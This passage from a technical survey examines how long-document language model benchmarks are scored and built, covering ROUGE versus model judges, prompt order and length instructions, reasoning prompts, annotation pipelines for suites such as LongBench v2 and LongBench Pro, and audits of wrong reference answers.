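ROUGE measures word overlap between a summary and a reference. ROUGE-1 compares single words and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Each can be calculated as an F1 score, and Shaham and colleagues combine all three by taking the cube root of their product.

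Suppose the reference is "The supplier must pay the buyer":

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer must pay the supplier | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| The vendor owes the purchaser money | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The first summary uses the same six words as the reference but reverses the obligation. It shares four of the reference's five word pairs, and their longest common subsequence is "the must pay the". The second summary is right but shares only the word "the" with the reference. Longer summaries rarely produce such extreme scores, because they usually share some names and phrases with the reference.

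Real results show the same weakness. On US government reports, a random 500-word passage scored 22.6 by the combined measure, higher than ChatGPT's summaries at 21.3 and lower than GPT-4's at 26.3. CoLT5, which other researchers had trained for the task, scored 41.0. Shaham and colleagues point out that general-purpose models had no training set to teach them the quirks of each dataset, so part of CoLT5's lead may reflect style.

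Yen and colleagues found that ROUGE-L could not even separate a small model from a much stronger one. The table shows scores for summaries of novels at 128K tokens, next to scores from their model judge:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.4 | 3.1 |

ROUGE-L also showed little of the benefit of reading more of each novel. When the input grew from 8K to 128K tokens, GPT-4o's score from the judge rose from 13.6 to 32.9, while its ROUGE-L score rose only from 15.9 to 17.0.

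### How HELMET's judge scores a summary

The judge that Yen and colleagues use for *HELMET* is GPT-4o, which they prompt with handwritten examples at each step:

1. Split the reference summary into claims that each state a single fact.
2. Check whether the model's summary supports each claim. The share it supports is the recall.
3. Check whether the reference supports each sentence in the model's summary. The share it supports is the precision.
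4. Combine precision and recall as F1.
5. Give the summary 1 for fluency if it is coherent and 0 if it is incoherent or repetitive, and multiply the F1 by this number.

For example, suppose a reference contains 20 claims and a model's summary covers 12 of them. The recall is 0.6. If the reference supports nine of the summary's ten sentences, the precision is 0.9. The F1 is then 0.72, and the final score is 72 if the summary is fluent and zero if it isn't.

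To validate the method, Yen and colleagues compared the judge with people. On summaries of novels, Cohen's kappa was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.91 means they agree on 95.5% of the decisions, and 0.76 means 88%.

This is good evidence that GPT-4o can compare short texts reliably, but not that the score measures everything a reader wants from a summary. The judge compares the summary with the reference without access to the novel. If a summary mentions an important event that the reference leaves out, its precision falls as if the event were invented. All claims also count equally, so leaving out the murderer's name lowers the score as much as leaving out the name of the village.

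### The dispute over scoring summaries

Suites released in 2026 still differ on whether they include summaries. Huang and colleagues leave open-ended summaries out of *ATLAS* because they consider word overlap a weak measure of quality, and because a model judge's scores depend on its version. If a company updates or withdraws that version, researchers can't tell whether a new score reflects a better summary or a different judge.

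In an older study, An and colleagues had judges choose between answers from Llama2-13b-chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k. Before the prompts specified an answer length, Llama2's win rate was 35.0% with GPT-4 as the judge and 55.8% with GPT-3.5, so changing the judge reversed the result.

Chen and colleagues keep summaries in *LongBench Pro* and score them without a judge. Each item has three reference summaries. Half of the score is semantic similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, and half is ROUGE-L. The formula takes the highest value of each measure over the references:

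$$\text{Score}=0.5\max_i \mathrm{SemSim}_i+0.5\max_i \mathrm{ROUGE\text{-}L}_i$$

The two highest values can come from different references. Suppose the similarities are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.78, and the ROUGE-L scores are 0.30, 0.22 and 0.35. The summary gets 0.60, the average of 0.85 and 0.35, although its best average against any single reference is 0.565. Using several references makes the score fairer to summaries with different wording or emphasis. But this method can miss serious factual errors, because a summary that swaps the buyer and the supplier may still score well on both measures.

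Yen and colleagues use model judges differently from An and colleagues, who ask the judge which of two answers is better, present each pair in both orders to reduce position bias, and report how often a model beats GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k. Yen and colleagues criticise this method for ignoring the available reference answers, but that seems mistaken. An and colleagues say that their judge depends mainly on the reference, and they instruct it not to reward details that the reference doesn't mention. A better criticism is that a win rate doesn't show what was wrong with the losing answer.

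In 2023, An and colleagues could not give their judge the full documents because they were too long. Many current models could read them, but a judge that reads a whole novel needs the same ability that the benchmark is testing. It might miss the same passage as the model it is grading and accept the resulting mistake. A safer method is to have people mark the relevant passages when they write the reference answer, then give the judge only those passages and the claims to check.

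Leaving summaries out keeps scores reproducible, but summarization is one of the main reasons people give long documents to a model. Having a judge model check individual claims seems the best compromise, since people can inspect each decision and there is some evidence that they agree with the judge. The designer should name the exact version of the judge and keep all the model outputs. If the judge has to change, both versions can then grade the same outputs to show how much of any difference in scores comes from the judge. Using a judge with public weights would avoid forced changes.

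Cost also limits the choice of scoring method. An and colleagues estimated in 2023 that judging four of their datasets with GPT-4 would cost about $100, so they chose 96 questions, which cost about $5 to judge. Prices have changed, but a method that checks every claim and sentence still requires many more decisions than one that compares two answers.

### Formats for the contract suite

The suite needs several formats, because lawyers ask for different kinds of answer:

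| Part of the review | Answer format | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Find the clause on liability | Clause number | Exact match |
| Decide whether the contract supports a statement, contradicts it or is silent | One of three labels | Share correct |
| Find clauses that break policy or contradict each other | List of clause numbers | F1 over the clauses |
| Count the payments due before a date | Number and list of payments | Exact match for the number, F1 for the list |
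| Advise on a dispute | Free text with clause numbers | Model judge, claim by claim |

The three labels should be equally common. If the contract supported 60% of the statements, a model could score 60% by always answering that the statement is supported. The payment count needs exact-match scoring because a lawyer can't use a number that is nearly right. The list of payments shows where a wrong count came from.

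For the advice task, lawyers should write the claims that a good answer should contain and mark any that are essential. An answer that misses an essential claim, such as a deadline for filing a lawsuit, should fail even if it covers everything else. Lawyers should also grade a sample of the answers themselves, including some on the longest contracts. If they often disagree with the judge, the designer should improve the claims or the judge's instructions before including the advice score in the main results.

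## Wording the instruction

If a scoring rule checks for a clause number, answers without one get no credit, so the prompt has to include a clear request for the number. Rewording or moving this request can change a score by tens of points, even if the model understands the document equally well.

### The parts of a prompt

Shaham and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand for each task in *ZeroSCROLLS*, using the same template. For questions about meetings, it looks like this:

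| Part | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Announces a transcript and a query, then: "Answer the query in one or more sentences." | Describes the task and sets the format |
| Context | "Transcript:" and the text | Shows where the document starts and what it is |
| Query | "Query:" and the question | Separates the question from the document |
| Response header | "Answer:" | Shows where the response should start |

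The requested format varies by task and can be a one-page summary, a paragraph, an option letter or a single phrase. If the answer may be missing from the text, the instruction gives the exact word to use in that case, "unanswerable". The hotel-review prompt includes sample percentages to illustrate the answer format.

The response header helps models that simply continue a text, which might otherwise continue the question. Chat software already marks the end of the user's message, so Shaham and colleagues dropped the header for chat models. They also instructed these models not to explain their answers in question-answering and aggregation tasks. For Claude, they added labels for the two speakers and asked for the final answer between tags, as its developer, Anthropic, recommended.

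Giving every model the same prompt is easier to defend as fair, but it can favour models that the wording happens to suit. Shaham and colleagues kept their templates largely but not entirely the same across models, and acknowledged that tailored prompts might raise scores.

### A correct answer with a low score

For the question about the burnt letter in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, the reference answer is "Laura Lyons". Suppose a model replies, "The initials on the burnt letter to Sir Charles belonged to Laura Lyons." *ZeroSCROLLS* ignores common words such as "the" and "to", which leaves eight words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.40. The wrong answer "Lucy Lyons" would score 0.50.

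Answer format affected the comparison between GPT-4 and Claude. On NarrativeQA, Claude had the higher F1, 32.6 against 27.6. But when the team checked 100 questions by hand and ignored the format, GPT-4 was right more often. In a separate sample of 200 answers, Claude used the requested format 191 times and GPT-4 71 times. The request for tags in Claude's prompt may have helped it, since GPT-4's prompt had nothing similar.

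Other models missed the format on other tasks. Claude wrote long answers about meetings, and every model wrote summaries of government reports that were too short, which lowered their scores. Yen and colleagues later found that a newer Claude model added so much conversational text on NarrativeQA that its F1 score fell below that of Llama-3.2-3B, a far smaller model.

One remedy is a more lenient scoring rule, such as substring match. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) used substring match in a test with Wikipedia pages because models varied in how well they followed an instruction to give only the name.

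### Before or after the document

*SCROLLS* puts the question before the document, whereas *ZeroSCROLLS* puts it after. Most language models can relate each token only to earlier ones, so if the question comes last, the model has to process the document without it. Putting the question first avoids this, but the whole document then separates the question from the answer.

Most of the evidence favours putting the question after the text. *Giraffe* (2023) compared putting it before and after the text on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. Up to 15K tokens, putting it after clearly helped on only one set, but at 24K and 32K it was better on both. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that scores dropped sharply on every benchmark tested when a multiple-choice question and its options came before the text.

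Unfamiliarity with prompts that put the options before the text doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy. The gap was almost the same for models with and without instruction training, and five worked examples improved accuracy by only 3.1%. The models could also still recall the options. *Lost in the Prompt Order* attributes the drop to models processing the prompt from start to end, which means they can't use the text while processing options that come before it.

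The benefit of putting the question at both the start and end of the prompt depends on the task. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that this greatly improved retrieval of a value paired with a given key. It made little difference to questions over several documents, where performance rose slightly when the evidence was at the very beginning and fell slightly elsewhere. Seeing the exact key in advance probably helps a model more than seeing a question whose answer could be worded in many ways.

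Repeating the instruction inside the document can help too. *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* (2024) tested this with answers at intervals of 10K tokens. Averaged over those positions, the accuracies on one dataset are:

| Document length | Ordinary prompt | Instruction repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20K tokens | 62.0 | 65.3 | 3.3 |
| 40K tokens | 57.6 | 63.2 | 5.6 |
| 80K tokens | 48.9 | 58.0 | 9.1 |

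In the 80K documents, accuracy rose from 46% to 60% for answers in the middle but hardly changed for answers at the very beginning or end. Every score is a multiple of 2, as it would be with 50 questions per position, so small differences may come from one or two questions. Few users would insert reminders into a contract, so reminders are better for diagnosing a failure than for the main score.

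*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) tested models on conversations of up to 64K tokens made up of earlier questions and answers. Models did much better when the task description was repeated just before the final question than when it appeared only at the top. This is surprising, because all the earlier answers showed the required format.

No single position for the instruction is best if the model has to answer questions about many parts of a document. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes a task in which models choose sentences to fill blanks throughout a long text. The instruction and the options normally come at the end. Moving them to the beginning or the middle improved accuracy for nearby blanks and lowered it for distant ones. A designer who tested only blanks near the end would conclude that the end is the best position.

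Developers' advice also differs. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting documents of 20,000 tokens or more near the top, above the question and instructions. Willison (2024) quotes an earlier version, which said that putting the question at the end could improve responses by up to 30% in tests. The guide *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts* reports that OpenAI got the best results with instructions at both ends of the text, and recommends putting them before the text if they appear only once.

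The order can change without the designer noticing. According to OpenAI's *Prompt guidance*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards place top-level instructions after the input in the Responses API, one of the interfaces programs use to access its models, so the same test script could produce a different prompt order for an older model. Designers should check where the instructions end up and publish the full prompt.

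For most suites, a good default is a short instruction, then the document, then the question with a reminder of the answer format. This order can also save money when several questions are about the same document, because some services can reuse the processing of the shared instruction and text, which they can't do if each prompt starts with a different question.

### Telling the model how long to answer

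An and colleagues noticed that models often wrote far more than the reference answer, which lowered their word-overlap scores, so they added the reference's length to the prompt. For example, if the reference has 50 words, the prompt says "Please summarize the opinions of the professor" and then "We need a 50-word summary".

The effect was dramatic on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The table gives F1, the average number of words by which answers exceeded the reference, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's:

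| Model | Length instruction | F1 | Extra words | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-100k | No | 9.84 | 135 | 56.19% |
| Claude-100k | Yes | 57.76 | 1 | 51.00% |
| ChatGLM2-32k | No | 31.45 | 3 | 33.71% |
| ChatGLM2-32k | Yes | 37.94 | −1 | 33.71% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | No | 8.29 | 90 | 38.99% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | Yes | 35.43 | 6 | 41.07% |

Without the length instruction, ChatGLM2's F1 was three times Claude's, mainly because ChatGLM2's answers were short. A correct answer that adds 135 words to a four-word reference can get an F1 of only about 0.06. With the instruction, Claude's F1 was well above ChatGLM2's.

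GPT-4's preference for Claude's answers fell slightly, by the equivalent of about five of the 104 questions. The large rise in F1 therefore reflects shorter answers rather than better reading. The fall could mean that the shorter answers left out something useful, or that GPT-4 had favoured the longer ones for their length, as An and colleagues note model judges tend to do.

Results on other tasks were mixed. On NarrativeQA, Claude's F1 rose from 10.39 to 19.09, but GPT-4's preference for its answers fell from 68.96% to 57.77%. On summaries of hotel reviews, both scores rose for Claude and both fell for ChatGLM2.

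### Did the scores come closer to human ratings?

An and colleagues tested this with 85 open-ended questions about 12 long documents. Three annotators rated the answers of seven models from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The team then compared the average ratings with the automatic scores, using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

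With the length instruction, the correlation with human ratings (tau) rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for ROUGE-L and reached 1 for GPT-4's judgements. Without the instruction, GPT-4 had already agreed best with people, and An and colleagues considered it the only automatic method that correlated with human ratings.

Seven models form 21 pairs. If tau compares the models' average scores, 0.5 means that ROUGE-L agreed with human judgments on the order of about 16 pairs, and 0.8 means about 19, so the improvement comes from about three pairs. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would agree on at least 16 pairs about 7% of the time, so the study is encouraging but too small to show how large the benefit is.

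### Does the length give away the answer?

Requesting an answer of the same length as the reference answer gives the model a hint. If a novel offers "Frankland" and "Laura Lyons" as possible letter-writers, a request for a two-word answer hints at "Laura Lyons". The problem is worse when some questions have no answer in the text, because a request for a one-word answer to a "why" question nearly gives away that the expected answer is "unanswerable".

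An and colleagues argue that a benchmark should test the content of an answer more than its length, and that users can easily ask for the length they want. This argument is good when the task is to write a summary. Asking for 50 words reveals how detailed the reference summary is, but a real user might make the same request. The argument is less convincing for factual questions, because users don't know how many words the answer has.

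Other suites have used safer length instructions. Yen and colleagues tell the model the length only for long outputs such as summaries. Chen and colleagues write a limit into the question, such as no more than 100 words for a summary of several chapters of a novel. For short answers, a designer can set one limit for the whole task, such as five words, so the limit gives no clue about any particular answer.

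A model can also fail to follow a length instruction. On average, LongChat-7b-16k's answers about meetings were 40 words too long without a length instruction and 70 words too long with one. Designers should therefore report how far answers deviate from the requested length.

### Failing to follow instructions on long inputs

In 2023, many developers extended the context windows of existing models by changing how the models represented token positions. An and colleagues found that some of these models lost track of the instruction on long inputs, and they called the resulting answers "invalid outputs". Llama 2 with a 16K window produced far more of them on questions with more than 4,000 input tokens than on shorter ones, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k produced very few at either length.

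The problem was most visible on open-ended tasks. Vicuna1.5-13b-16k, an extended version of Llama 2, averaged 43.46 on closed-ended tasks, compared with 39.01 for Llama2-13b-chat, which read at most 4,000 tokens. But on open-ended tasks, the GPT-4 judge gave Vicuna a win rate of only 34.11%, below Llama2-13b-chat's 42.44%.

An and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained many closed-ended questions, so the models were better trained to follow those instructions. The scoring may also contribute, because a model can pick the right letter by chance but can't write a good summary that way. Vicuna and Llama2-13b-chat also differed in instruction training, so the longer window may not fully explain the difference between them.

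A low score on a long document can mean that the model didn't understand the text, or that it understood it but didn't do what the prompt asked. Yen and colleagues found that getting the facts right and citing the right passages were only weakly related across models, and concluded that recalling facts and following instructions are separate abilities.

Reporting the share of valid answers at each length helps separate invalid answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 98% of questions at 10K tokens and 70% at 70K, and 80% of its valid answers are correct at both lengths. Its overall score falls from 78% to 56%, entirely because of invalid answers. This calculation can still mislead, since a model may fail to give valid answers mainly on the hardest questions.

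Answers in an invalid format should count as failures in the main score if users would find them useless. But a designer who claims that a benchmark measures reading should also publish a score that ignores format.

### Worked examples with a placeholder

A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so when given a contract and a question, it might write another question instead of an answer. Two worked examples in the prompt give it a question-and-answer pattern to continue.

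Adding two examples, each with its own 128K-token document, would triple the length of the prompt. For questions about long documents and summaries of them, Yen and colleagues therefore replace the document in each example with a placeholder phrase. The examples still show what a question and its answer look like, but not how to find the answer in a text.

Yen and colleagues tested models with and without two examples at 128K tokens and averaged three runs. These are some of the results, with the score without examples first:

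| Model | Re-ranking | Key lookup | Natural Questions | Questions on novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.1 → 7.5 | 77.3 → 98.0 | 45.7 → 44.9 | 36.1 → 36.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-trained | 5.4 → 13.8 | 96.0 → 95.7 | 48.4 → 48.9 | 29.1 → 37.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 42.7 → 46.8 | 99.3 → 36.7 | 59.4 → 63.0 | 49.1 → 51.3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 46.6 → 48.7 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 58.5 → 61.9 | 29.8 → 48.6 |

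They conclude that both base and instruction-trained models benefit significantly, but the gains are uneven. Across 11 models and five tasks, scores rose in 38 of 55 comparisons. All 11 models improved at re-ranking, which requires the model to output a list of passage numbers, an unusual format. On Natural Questions and multiple-choice questions about novels, scores rose in only 10 of 22 comparisons.

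Adding examples to the prompt can also lower scores. The May version of GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 36.7 on key lookup when examples were added, while the August version stayed at 100. A designer who tested only the May version, and only with examples, would have reported a serious weakness in retrieval that almost disappears without them.

Other parts of the prompt and test program can matter even more. The instruction-trained Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.2 on multiple-choice questions about novels when tested with the original code of another benchmark, ∞Bench. This is far below the guessing rate, so most of its responses probably contained no usable letter. In *HELMET*, the same model scored 42.0 on these questions, and 36.0 without the examples, so most of the improvement came from other changes, such as clearer instructions and a better program for extracting answers.

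### Direct answers and step-by-step reasoning

Telling a model "Do not provide any explanation" makes its answer easy to score but stops it from working through the problem in its response. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues wrote two versions of every prompt in *LongBench Pro*. Both describe the task, add any supporting material and show a sample output that differs from the real answer. In the direct version, the model is asked for only a fixed marker followed by the answer. In the reasoning version, it is asked to "Think step by step" and then give the marker and the answer. In both cases, a program reads only what follows the marker.

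Only half of the 46 models received both versions. The rest had built-in reasoning, so they always received the direct prompt, and Chen and colleagues switched the reasoning on and off where possible. The gains can be calculated from the published scores:

| Type of model | Number | What changed | Average gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, no built-in reasoning | 23 | The prompt | 3.5 | −3.1 to 11.3 |
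| Reasoning can be switched on or off | 11 | The model's setting | 11.9 | 8.2 to 16.2 |
| Always reasons | 12 | Nothing | – | – |

Claude-4-Sonnet's score, for example, rose from 56.07 to 69.87 with reasoning switched on. Llama-3.1-405B's score rose only from 40.07 to 40.66 with the reasoning prompt, and five smaller models scored lower with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need training in reasoning to benefit much from reasoning, and that a prompt is a poor substitute for that training.

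That holds for most of the models, but four instruction-trained Qwen3 models gained 8.9 to 11.3 points from the prompt alone. One of them has only 4 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. Their training may have included many examples of written reasoning, even though their developer didn't release them as reasoning models.

The comparison changes the output limit as well as the wording. Models could write up to 1,000 tokens when answering directly, but 8,000 or 32,000 when reasoning. Reasoning needs the extra room, but the larger limit could also help a model that only needs to write a long list.

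An average can hide gains and losses on different items. With the reasoning prompt, Llama-3.1-405B's score rose from 55.45 to 61.36 on the easiest items but fell from 33.44 to 29.81 on the hardest. Chen and colleagues see a similar pattern in models with built-in reasoning, which gain less on the hardest items. However, they labelled difficulty by which items a group of models, including Llama-3.1-405B, answered correctly. If they used answers written with reasoning, the easy group would contain items on which reasoning had happened to work, which would exaggerate the pattern.

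Longer inputs may also make a model reason less. *Reasoning on Multiple Needles In A Haystack* (2025) asked models to write out their thinking before answering and counted the tokens in it. It suggests that accuracy may fall on longer inputs because the written thinking gets shorter and leaves out information. Designers can check for this by recording the number of reasoning tokens at each input length, along with the output limit and any reasoning setting.

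### A prompt for contract questions

For a task that asks which clauses break company policy, the prompt could have these parts:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Read the contract and answer the question. You may reason first. On the last line, write 'Answer:' and the clause numbers, separated by commas. If no clause applies, write 'Answer: none'." |
| Worked examples | Two questions with answers, one of them "Answer: none", and "[contract omitted]" in place of each text |
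| Document | "Contract:" and the full text |
| Question | "Question: Which clauses break the policy below?" and the policy |
| Reminder | "End with 'Answer:' and the clause numbers, or 'none'." |

The prompt omits the number of clauses to list, because including it would reveal part of the answer. The worked examples should use clause numbers that aren't correct answers elsewhere in the suite, so that copied numbers are easy to detect.

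Before choosing the final wording, the designer should write two alternatives with the same meaning and test all three versions on a sample of short and long contracts. Suppose model A scores 71, 74 and 69 with the three prompts, and model B scores 73, 70 and 72. Model B scores higher with the first and third prompts and model A with the second, but their averages are close, at 71.3 and 71.7. The designer should then report the range of scores for each model and not rank them.

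## Writing and checking the questions

If the answer key for a contract question is wrong, the score will be wrong however the prompt is worded. Keys get harder to write as documents get longer. A lawyer can confirm that clause 12.3 caps liability by reading that clause, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that clauses 4.2 and 9.1 are the only ones that break a policy. A contract of 70,000 tokens has roughly 55,000 words, which takes nearly four hours to read at 250 words a minute. The person who writes the question also has to read all of it, because an amendment near the end could change the answer.

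Four suites dealt with this in different ways:

| Suite | Who writes the questions | What models do | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LongBench* (MultiFieldQA) | Three doctoral students | Nothing | That the text supports each answer |
| *L-Eval* (12 of 20 sub-tasks) | The makers of older datasets | Claude looks for faulty items | Items that Claude disputes |
| *LongBench v2* | 97 annotators | Three models screen out easy questions | Difficulty and correctness, against the clock |
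| *LongBench Pro* | Five models | Draft the questions, then try to answer them | Every question and every part of the answer |

### Doctoral students and a second look at old data

For MultiFieldQA, Bai and colleagues had three doctoral students write a question and an answer for each text, with the evidence spread through the documents. The students preferred questions with definitive answers. Only 350 of the 4,750 items in *LongBench* were written this way. The English texts average 4,559 words, or about 18 minutes of reading, so one person can know everything that a text does and doesn't contain. A 100,000-word novel would take nearly seven hours to read.

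An and colleagues took most of their sub-tasks from older datasets, where they found many questions that had nothing to do with the accompanying text. They gave each document and question to Claude-100k and asked for an answer with an explanation. If Claude's answer differed greatly from the reference answer, or Claude replied that the text didn't contain the answer, a person corrected the item or removed it.

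This helps people find suspicious items, but it misses any wrong reference that Claude agrees with. Claude-100k was also one of the models in the ranking. People rechecked wrong references that lowered its score but not those that raised it, so the cleaned data probably favours Claude slightly. Claude could also read only about half of the longest document in *L-Eval*.

### LongBench v2: experts against the clock

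For *LongBench v2*, Bai and colleagues recruited 97 people who held or were studying for a degree, and chose 24 of them as reviewers. Each question went through these steps:

1. The annotator uploads documents that he or she has read or used. Software rejects anything under 8,192 words or too similar to earlier uploads.
2. The annotator writes a question with four options, the answer and the supporting evidence. The guidelines rule out large counts, simple look-ups, questions that need much outside knowledge and questions that are difficult only for the sake of it.
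3. GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4-Air and GLM-4-Flash try the question. If all three get it right, it goes back to the annotator.
4. A reviewer tries it with a search tool, and may give up after 15 minutes. A correct answer within three minutes sends the question back. The reviewer then sees the reference and the evidence, and judges whether the answer is objective and correct.
5. The annotator revises rejected questions, up to five times.

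Writers earned 100 CNY for each accepted question, plus up to 50 for a long document and 50 for difficulty. Reviewers got 25 CNY per question. The whole set took more than two months and cost 100,000 CNY, or about 199 CNY for each of the 503 questions. The difficulty bonus conflicts with the guidelines, which tell writers not to force difficulty.

In the manual review, 4% of submissions were rejected because the question was unsuitable, 7% because it was too easy and 4% because the answer was wrong. But the median document has 54,000 words, which take over three and a half hours to read, so a reviewer with 15 minutes mostly compares the answer with the evidence the annotator supplied. This will catch a misread passage, but it is much less likely to reveal that another passage 200 pages away contradicts it.

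The final check has the same limit. Bai and colleagues compared 70 answers with their evidence, found 68 fully correct and estimated an error rate of about 3%. Two errors in 70 are compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 10%.

The human baseline of 53.7% also comes from the reviewers' attempts. They answered all 192 "easy" questions correctly but only 25.1% of the 311 "hard" ones, which is no better than guessing. Much of this gap comes from the definition of "hard", which requires that the reviewer couldn't solve the question within 10 minutes and that at least two of the three models failed. The baseline also somewhat understates human ability, because questions that a reviewer solved quickly were changed or left out.

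### LongBench Pro: models draft, people verify

Chen and colleagues reversed the roles. Their annotators worked through each document like this:

1. Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking draft candidate questions for a given task, each with an answer, a reason for the design and a worked solution that cites the text.
2. An annotator checks that the question fits the task, then follows the solution through the document to check the answer. Small faults can be repaired, and anything worse means discarding the question.
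3. The same five models try to answer the question. If all of them succeed, the annotator normally discards it.
4. The annotator keeps the best surviving question, or moves on to another document if there is none.
5. An expert in long texts reviews it and sends it back if necessary.

Next, in a separate answer review, two annotators independently check each part of the reference, then look through the answers of five advanced models for parts that the reference lacks. An expert settles any doubts. Chen and colleagues chose this design because they found that people were better at judging whether a given part is right, while models were better at suggesting parts that someone may have missed. The project paid its 63 annotators 50 RMB an hour. Twelve of them were experts with two months of special training.

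Chen and colleagues audited 300 of the 1,500 items, spread evenly over tasks, languages and lengths. The answers were fully correct for 97.3% of them, and eight items were faulty. The error rate for the whole suite is probably between about 1% and 5%, or 17 to 78 items.

They also compared three ways of writing questions on 50 documents. Three experts scored the results from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including difficulty and correctness:

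| Method | Average quality | Time needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.948 | Rises steeply with length | Incomplete answers |
| Models only | 0.896 | Low at every length | Invented answers, easy questions |
| Models draft, people verify | 0.961 | Rises slowly with length | None stands out |

Chen and colleagues say the time for purely human writing grows exponentially. But their document lengths double from one level to the next, so even time proportional to length would double at each level.

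The joint method convincingly saves time, but its quality score is only 0.0125 higher than that of human writing. If the published spreads of about 0.04 are standard deviations across items, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Questions also score higher on part of the quality measure if the five models fail them, and the joint method selects for such questions. The more useful finding is that purely human answers were the least correct of the three, because people overlooked parts of the answer. This supports having models search for omissions, even if people write all the questions.

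### What a wrong reference does to the score

Let r be the share of items with a wrong reference, a the share of sound items that a model answers correctly, and m the share of faulty items on which its answer happens to match the wrong reference. The expected score is

$$s = (1-r)\,a + r\,m$$

A perfect model has a = 1 and m = 0, since it never gives a wrong answer. Its score is 1 − r, so a 3% error rate caps the score at 97 and a 10% rate at 90. Errors hardly affect the gap between two models with the same m. The gap is multiplied by 1 − r, so a 5-point lead becomes 4.85 points with 3% errors and 4.5 with 10%.

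Errors do far more damage when they fall on the questions that separate the models. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Model A answers 95 correctly, and model B answers 90 of those 95. Now make three references wrong:

| Where the wrong references are | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 95 | 90 | 5 |
| On questions both models answer correctly | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| On questions only A answers correctly | 92 | 90 | 2 |
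| The same, and B's mistakes match the references | 92 | 93 | −1 |

The last row is plausible if the annotator fell into the same trap as the weaker model.

In *LongBench Pro*, many answers can earn partial credit, and Chen and colleagues estimate the total effect of the faulty items at only 0.96 points. That is much smaller than most differences in their table, but larger than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.81-point lead over GPT-5. Most of the loss presumably affects both models equally, but a lead smaller than the known error is still too small to rank one above the other.

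### Audits of other benchmarks

The best evidence on long documents comes from MMLongBench-Doc, which has 1,082 questions on 135 PDF files averaging about 21,000 tokens. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) re-examined questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but scored zero on, and corrected 106 of them. The recorded answer was wrong in 26 of these and incomplete in 16. Another 38 had a faulty or ambiguous question, and 14 were labelled "Not answerable" although the document held the answer. Ten referred to a document that wasn't in the collection, because a different file had its name. The remaining two had an answer that the document didn't support.

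Some of the mistakes are easy to make in any long document. An annotator counted 17 entries in a table that had 15, because some cells ran over two lines. Another left out the minus sign when recording a 60.3% fall in an allowance. One question asked for a company's "total debt", which has several correct values depending on whether leases and short-term loans count.

Zhang argues that such errors lower a strong system's score but have little effect on a weak one's, because the weak system would have got the question wrong anyway. The audit favours that conclusion because it checked only questions on which a system had lost points, so it would miss a wrong reference answer that rewards a common mistake. Zhang works for PageIndex, which sells document question answering. He acknowledges that the error rate across the whole benchmark is unknown.

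*How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* (2026) separately corrected the same benchmark, changing 251 items and removing 16, together a quarter of the total. That count includes typing errors and vague wording, so the two audits don't contradict each other, but they show how much an error rate depends on what the auditor counts.

Audits of very hard short-text benchmarks have found even more errors. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert questions, which its makers selected partly because leading models failed them. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research group FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading, and that the original experts had spent only a few minutes on each question. The exam's makers later put the rate at 18%.

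In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used experts and models to check all of Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Because models helped with the checking, some reference answers may have shifted towards what models tend to answer, though experts made the final decisions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026), experts reviewed error cases from six physics benchmarks and traced 63% of them to the benchmarks themselves.

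Selecting questions that models fail makes this problem worse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong references, and a model answers 70% of the sound questions correctly but matches only 5% of the wrong references. If the designer keeps only the questions the model fails, 288 sound and 38 faulty ones remain. Selection alone has raised the error rate from 4% to almost 12%.

*LongBench v2* uses a less strict rule, rejecting only questions that all three models answer correctly. If the models do so for 30% of the sound drafts and none of the faulty ones, the error rate rises from 4% to 5.6%. Under either rule, wrong reference answers are concentrated among the questions that look hardest, so those deserve the most checking.

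### Is the filter unfair to the models that do the filtering?

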